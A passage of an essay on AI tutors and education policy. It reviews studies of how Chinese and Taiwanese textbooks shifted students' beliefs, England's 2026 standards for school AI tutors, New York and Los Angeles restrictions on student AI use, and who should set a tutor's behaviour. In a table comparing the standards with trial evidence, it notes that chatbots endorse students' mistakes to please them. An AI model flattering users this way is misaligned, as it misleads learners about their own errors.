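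Students with the new books were younger and came from different places, so simply comparing them with students who had the old books would not isolate the books' effect. The researchers relied on the fact that provinces changed books in different years. Henan switched for students starting high school in 2008, and Sichuan in 2010. Students who started in Henan in 2007 and 2008 were a year apart but studied different books, while in Sichuan both year groups studied the old one. If trust in officials rises between the two year groups in Henan but not in Sichuan, the new book is the likely cause. This method, called *difference in differences*, cancels out lasting differences between the provinces and national changes that affect both.

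Provinces didn't switch at random. Richer ones tended to go first, and each had to train its teachers. But attitudes weren't moving in the intended direction before the switch, and accounting for provincial income and steady trends in each province didn't change the results.

Students with the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits. These changes were mostly around 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (SD), about as large as the better gains from maths software. The books didn't achieve some of their other aims. Students' sense of national identity and their political activity didn't clearly change, and their support for protecting the environment, if anything, fell.

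Two details count against the possibility that students had only learned which answer was safe to give. The most common rating of trust in local government was 3 out of 5 under both the old and new textbooks, but the share of students choosing 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points under the new ones. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, so the new books hadn't made students give higher ratings to everything.

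The sample is a weakness because all the students attended one elite university and only 18.6 per cent of those invited answered the survey. The researchers later persuaded 347 students who hadn't answered to fill in a paper version, and the effects went in the same direction on 8 of 12 measures. Other young people might respond more or less strongly.

Economists have since developed better methods for reforms that start at different times. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, used one on the same survey. They compared provinces that switched in 2007 and 2008 only with provinces that hadn't yet switched. They estimated that the new books raised the share of students with relatively high trust in the central government by 15 to 29 percentage points, depending on the year group. Each estimate could be wrong by nearly 20 points either way.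 The result supports the original finding but isn't an independent replication, because it uses the same students' answers.

In 1997, Taiwan introduced junior-high textbooks that covered its own history in 116 pages, up from 16. Children born from September 1984 onward used the new books. *Curriculum and National Identity* (Chen, Lin and Yang, 2022) used national surveys to compare people born just before and just after that cut-off. Among those taught from the old books, 61 per cent considered themselves only Taiwanese when they were about 20. The new books raised this share by 18 points, which is nearly half of the 39 per cent who would otherwise have answered differently.

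The new books had little effect on views about independence. About a decade after leaving junior high school, people who had used the old books were as likely to call themselves Taiwanese as those who had used the new ones, because society had moved in the same direction. The new books seem to have sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

In both places students studied the books for years to prepare for an entrance exam. In Taiwan the books affected only academic-track students, who probably studied hardest. An AI tutor that students can ignore would probably influence them less, although unlike a textbook it can answer their doubts. Cantoni and colleagues found no clear change in how teachers taught, so their results are strong evidence that governments can influence students' beliefs through teaching materials. But both studies concern opinions, so they provide almost no evidence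 about whether a tutor could make a generation more persistent or more willing to check its work.

### What England expects of a tutor

The English government has written down how it thinks a tutor should teach. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), published in January, sets product safety standards for companies that supply schools and colleges. The standards are non-statutory, as Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal, though some overlap with existing law on data and children's safety.

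By default, a tutor shouldn't give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should ask for a first step or what the student already understands, then give hints and gradually add detail. It may show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". Students should need a teacher's approval, or at least face some obstacle, before switching to a mode that gives solutions more readily. ChatGPT's study mode wouldn't meet this requirement unless the school locked it.

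The tutor should also report to teachers how often students ask it to do their thinking and how often it does so. Signs of this include students clicking to reveal a solution and pasting text into an answer box. Flattery and unjustified confidence count as manipulation.

| What the department expects | What the trials show |
|---|---|
| No full solutions or worked examples by default | Copying answers teaches little, but novices often learn more from worked examples than from solving problems |
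| Hints first | Guiding questions won in the fencing experiment, and hints lost to immediate explanations in the trial by Cao and colleagues |
| A genuine attempt before the solution | Fairly good support for procedures that students partly know, and less for young children |
| Reports to teachers on offloading | Untested, although reports on which problems a class got wrong were part of ASSISTments, which raised scores |
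| No flattery | Chatbots do endorse mistakes to please students, but what this does to learning is largely unmeasured |
| No unjustified confidence | Students adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed doubt, with mixed effects on learning |

The rule that students should attempt a problem before getting help has the best support. In *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Phillipson said that pupils learn when they make a genuine effort first. That is often true, but the studies Sinha and Kapur pooled favoured explaining first for children aged about seven to eleven.

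The ban on worked examples seems too broad. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, and the only one it names is reviewing what students already know. Worked examples help novices most, which suggests that the exceptions should favor students who are new to the material.

The reports could mislead teachers. They would record offloading when a student reveals a solution to use as a worked example. Whether an attempt is "genuine" will be hard to judge, since a student can type any number to unlock the answer. According to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, the university and the department are still collecting examples of what the standards mean in practice.

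Some less noticed rules may matter as much. The department counts persistent questioning without a clear teaching purpose as a way of artificially prolonging use, which would cover tutors that keep asking questions after a student has finished. It tells companies to avoid characters that suggest a personality, except in short role-play, a rule that would probably exclude the cartoon teachers that may have made Goblins popular in Arizona. It also expects each company to publish a plan covering the effects it predicts its product will have on children's development, how it will measure them and when it will review them. I think this is the most valuable rule, because it could produce the evidence that the others lack.

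The standards cover products meant for schools. They don't cover the ordinary chatbots students use at home, and much of the evidence of harm comes from that use.

### Restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

New York City has responded more bluntly. On 2 September 2026, it announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI through eighth grade. Gould (2026) reports in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that this affects about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's students. High-school students may use AI in limited ways, for subjects such as AI literacy and career preparation. Assistive technology remains available to students with disabilities and students learning English.

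According to Taitt in *No AI until high school*, teachers can still use approved AI tools to plan lessons and translate materials, but not to grade work. Parents' groups had campaigned for a moratorium, and more than half of the City Council had signed a letter asking the city to stop expanding AI in classrooms. The policy also limits middle-school students to 45 minutes a day on individual devices. Remedial maths sessions like those in Tennessee, which last up to 40 minutes, could take up nearly all of that time even without AI.

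Los Angeles has also restricted students' use of AI (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*).

England restricts how a tutor behaves, while New York restricts which students may use one. A ban is much easier to enforce, because a principal can see whether a class is using a chatbot but can't easily tell whether the chatbot waited for a student to make a genuine attempt. A ban also denies students the benefits of good tutors, though these are probably small at present for the ages New York covers. The NUMI tutor's gain in Tennessee was small and uncertain, and the elementary-school students in Robinson's trials hardly used their reading program.

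The benefits of a ban may be small too. The ALEKS data suggest that students rely on chatbots mainly when unsupervised, and a classroom ban doesn't affect homework. New York could at least use the year to plan a test. If it first brought tutors back in a randomly chosen half of its schools, the other half would provide the comparison that Cantoni and colleagues got from China's provinces.

### Who is best placed to decide?

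At least five groups have some claim to decide how a tutor treats students.

| | What they know | Whom they answer to | Room for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How millions of students use the tutor, but little about any one class | Customers and regulators, rarely students | Little, if everyone gets the same default |
| Governments | Research they can commission | Voters, where elections are free | Little, if one rule or product covers a country |
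| Schools and teachers | The students and the course | Parents, inspectors and local officials | A good deal |
| Parents | Their own child | Mostly themselves, within the law | A good deal between families, less within one |
| Students | What they are trying to do tonight | Themselves, as they live with the result | The most |

Developers have the data and the technical skill. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should treat requests such as homework help, which lets outsiders object, but parents who object can't vote the company out.

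Governments can require evidence that a single school couldn't get, and in democracies they can be voted out. But China's politics textbooks came from a government too. Amy Gutmann's account of democratic education offers a way to judge what a government may decide for schools. She divides authority over schooling among parents, citizens and professional educators, and holds that none of them, not even a majority, may use schools to repress rational deliberation about different ways of life. A textbook designed to produce approval of the government's own institutions fails that condition, but England's rule about hints doesn't, even if it turns out to rest on a mistaken view of how children learn.

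Teachers know which students are stuck and which are just in a hurry, but they vary in skill. The geometry tutor helped only the experienced teacher's students, which suggests that letting teachers adjust a tutor's settings without training would help some classes and hurt others. Parents know things about a child that teachers don't, and they have a strong claim to a say when a tutor raises moral questions, but a weaker one over how many hints come before an algebra answer.

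Students in England asked for more than easier help, although students may seem the least qualified to choose an AI tutor's values because those in Turkey misjudged what they had learned. More than a thousand students took part in the English discussions, held for the Department for Education. Davies, whose organisation was involved, reports that pupils themselves raised the idea of a "schools mode", which resembles the rule against giving full solutions by default. They wanted proof that tools were safe, accurate and fair before schools used them. They expected the government to provide that proof and also wanted a say in the decisions. Phillipson reports that they valued personal attention from teachers and time with friends, and wanted AI to support both.

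Those are summaries by the organisers and the minister, who both had reasons to like the responses. They still weaken the charge that adults impose the withholding of answers at school on unwilling children. But a group can want a schools mode without every member consenting to it, so a student checking finished work should be able to skip the questions.

Different people should probably make different decisions. Governments can require honesty, testing and publication of the results without choosing one product for every school. Teachers should decide how long a tutor withholds an answer, because the evidence differs so much between tasks and students. Neither a ministry nor a company should choose the conclusion on abortion and similar questions. Older students should be able to overrule the tutor more often than younger ones.

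This depends on developers building tutors that schools can adjust, as Google tried to do with LearnLM. Even then, most busy teachers will probably keep the default settings, so whoever chooses them will decide for most students. A school system could reduce that power by asking each school to choose its settings when it first installs the tutor, with the evidence for each option on the same screen. Schools would choose differently, and researchers could then track how their students fared.
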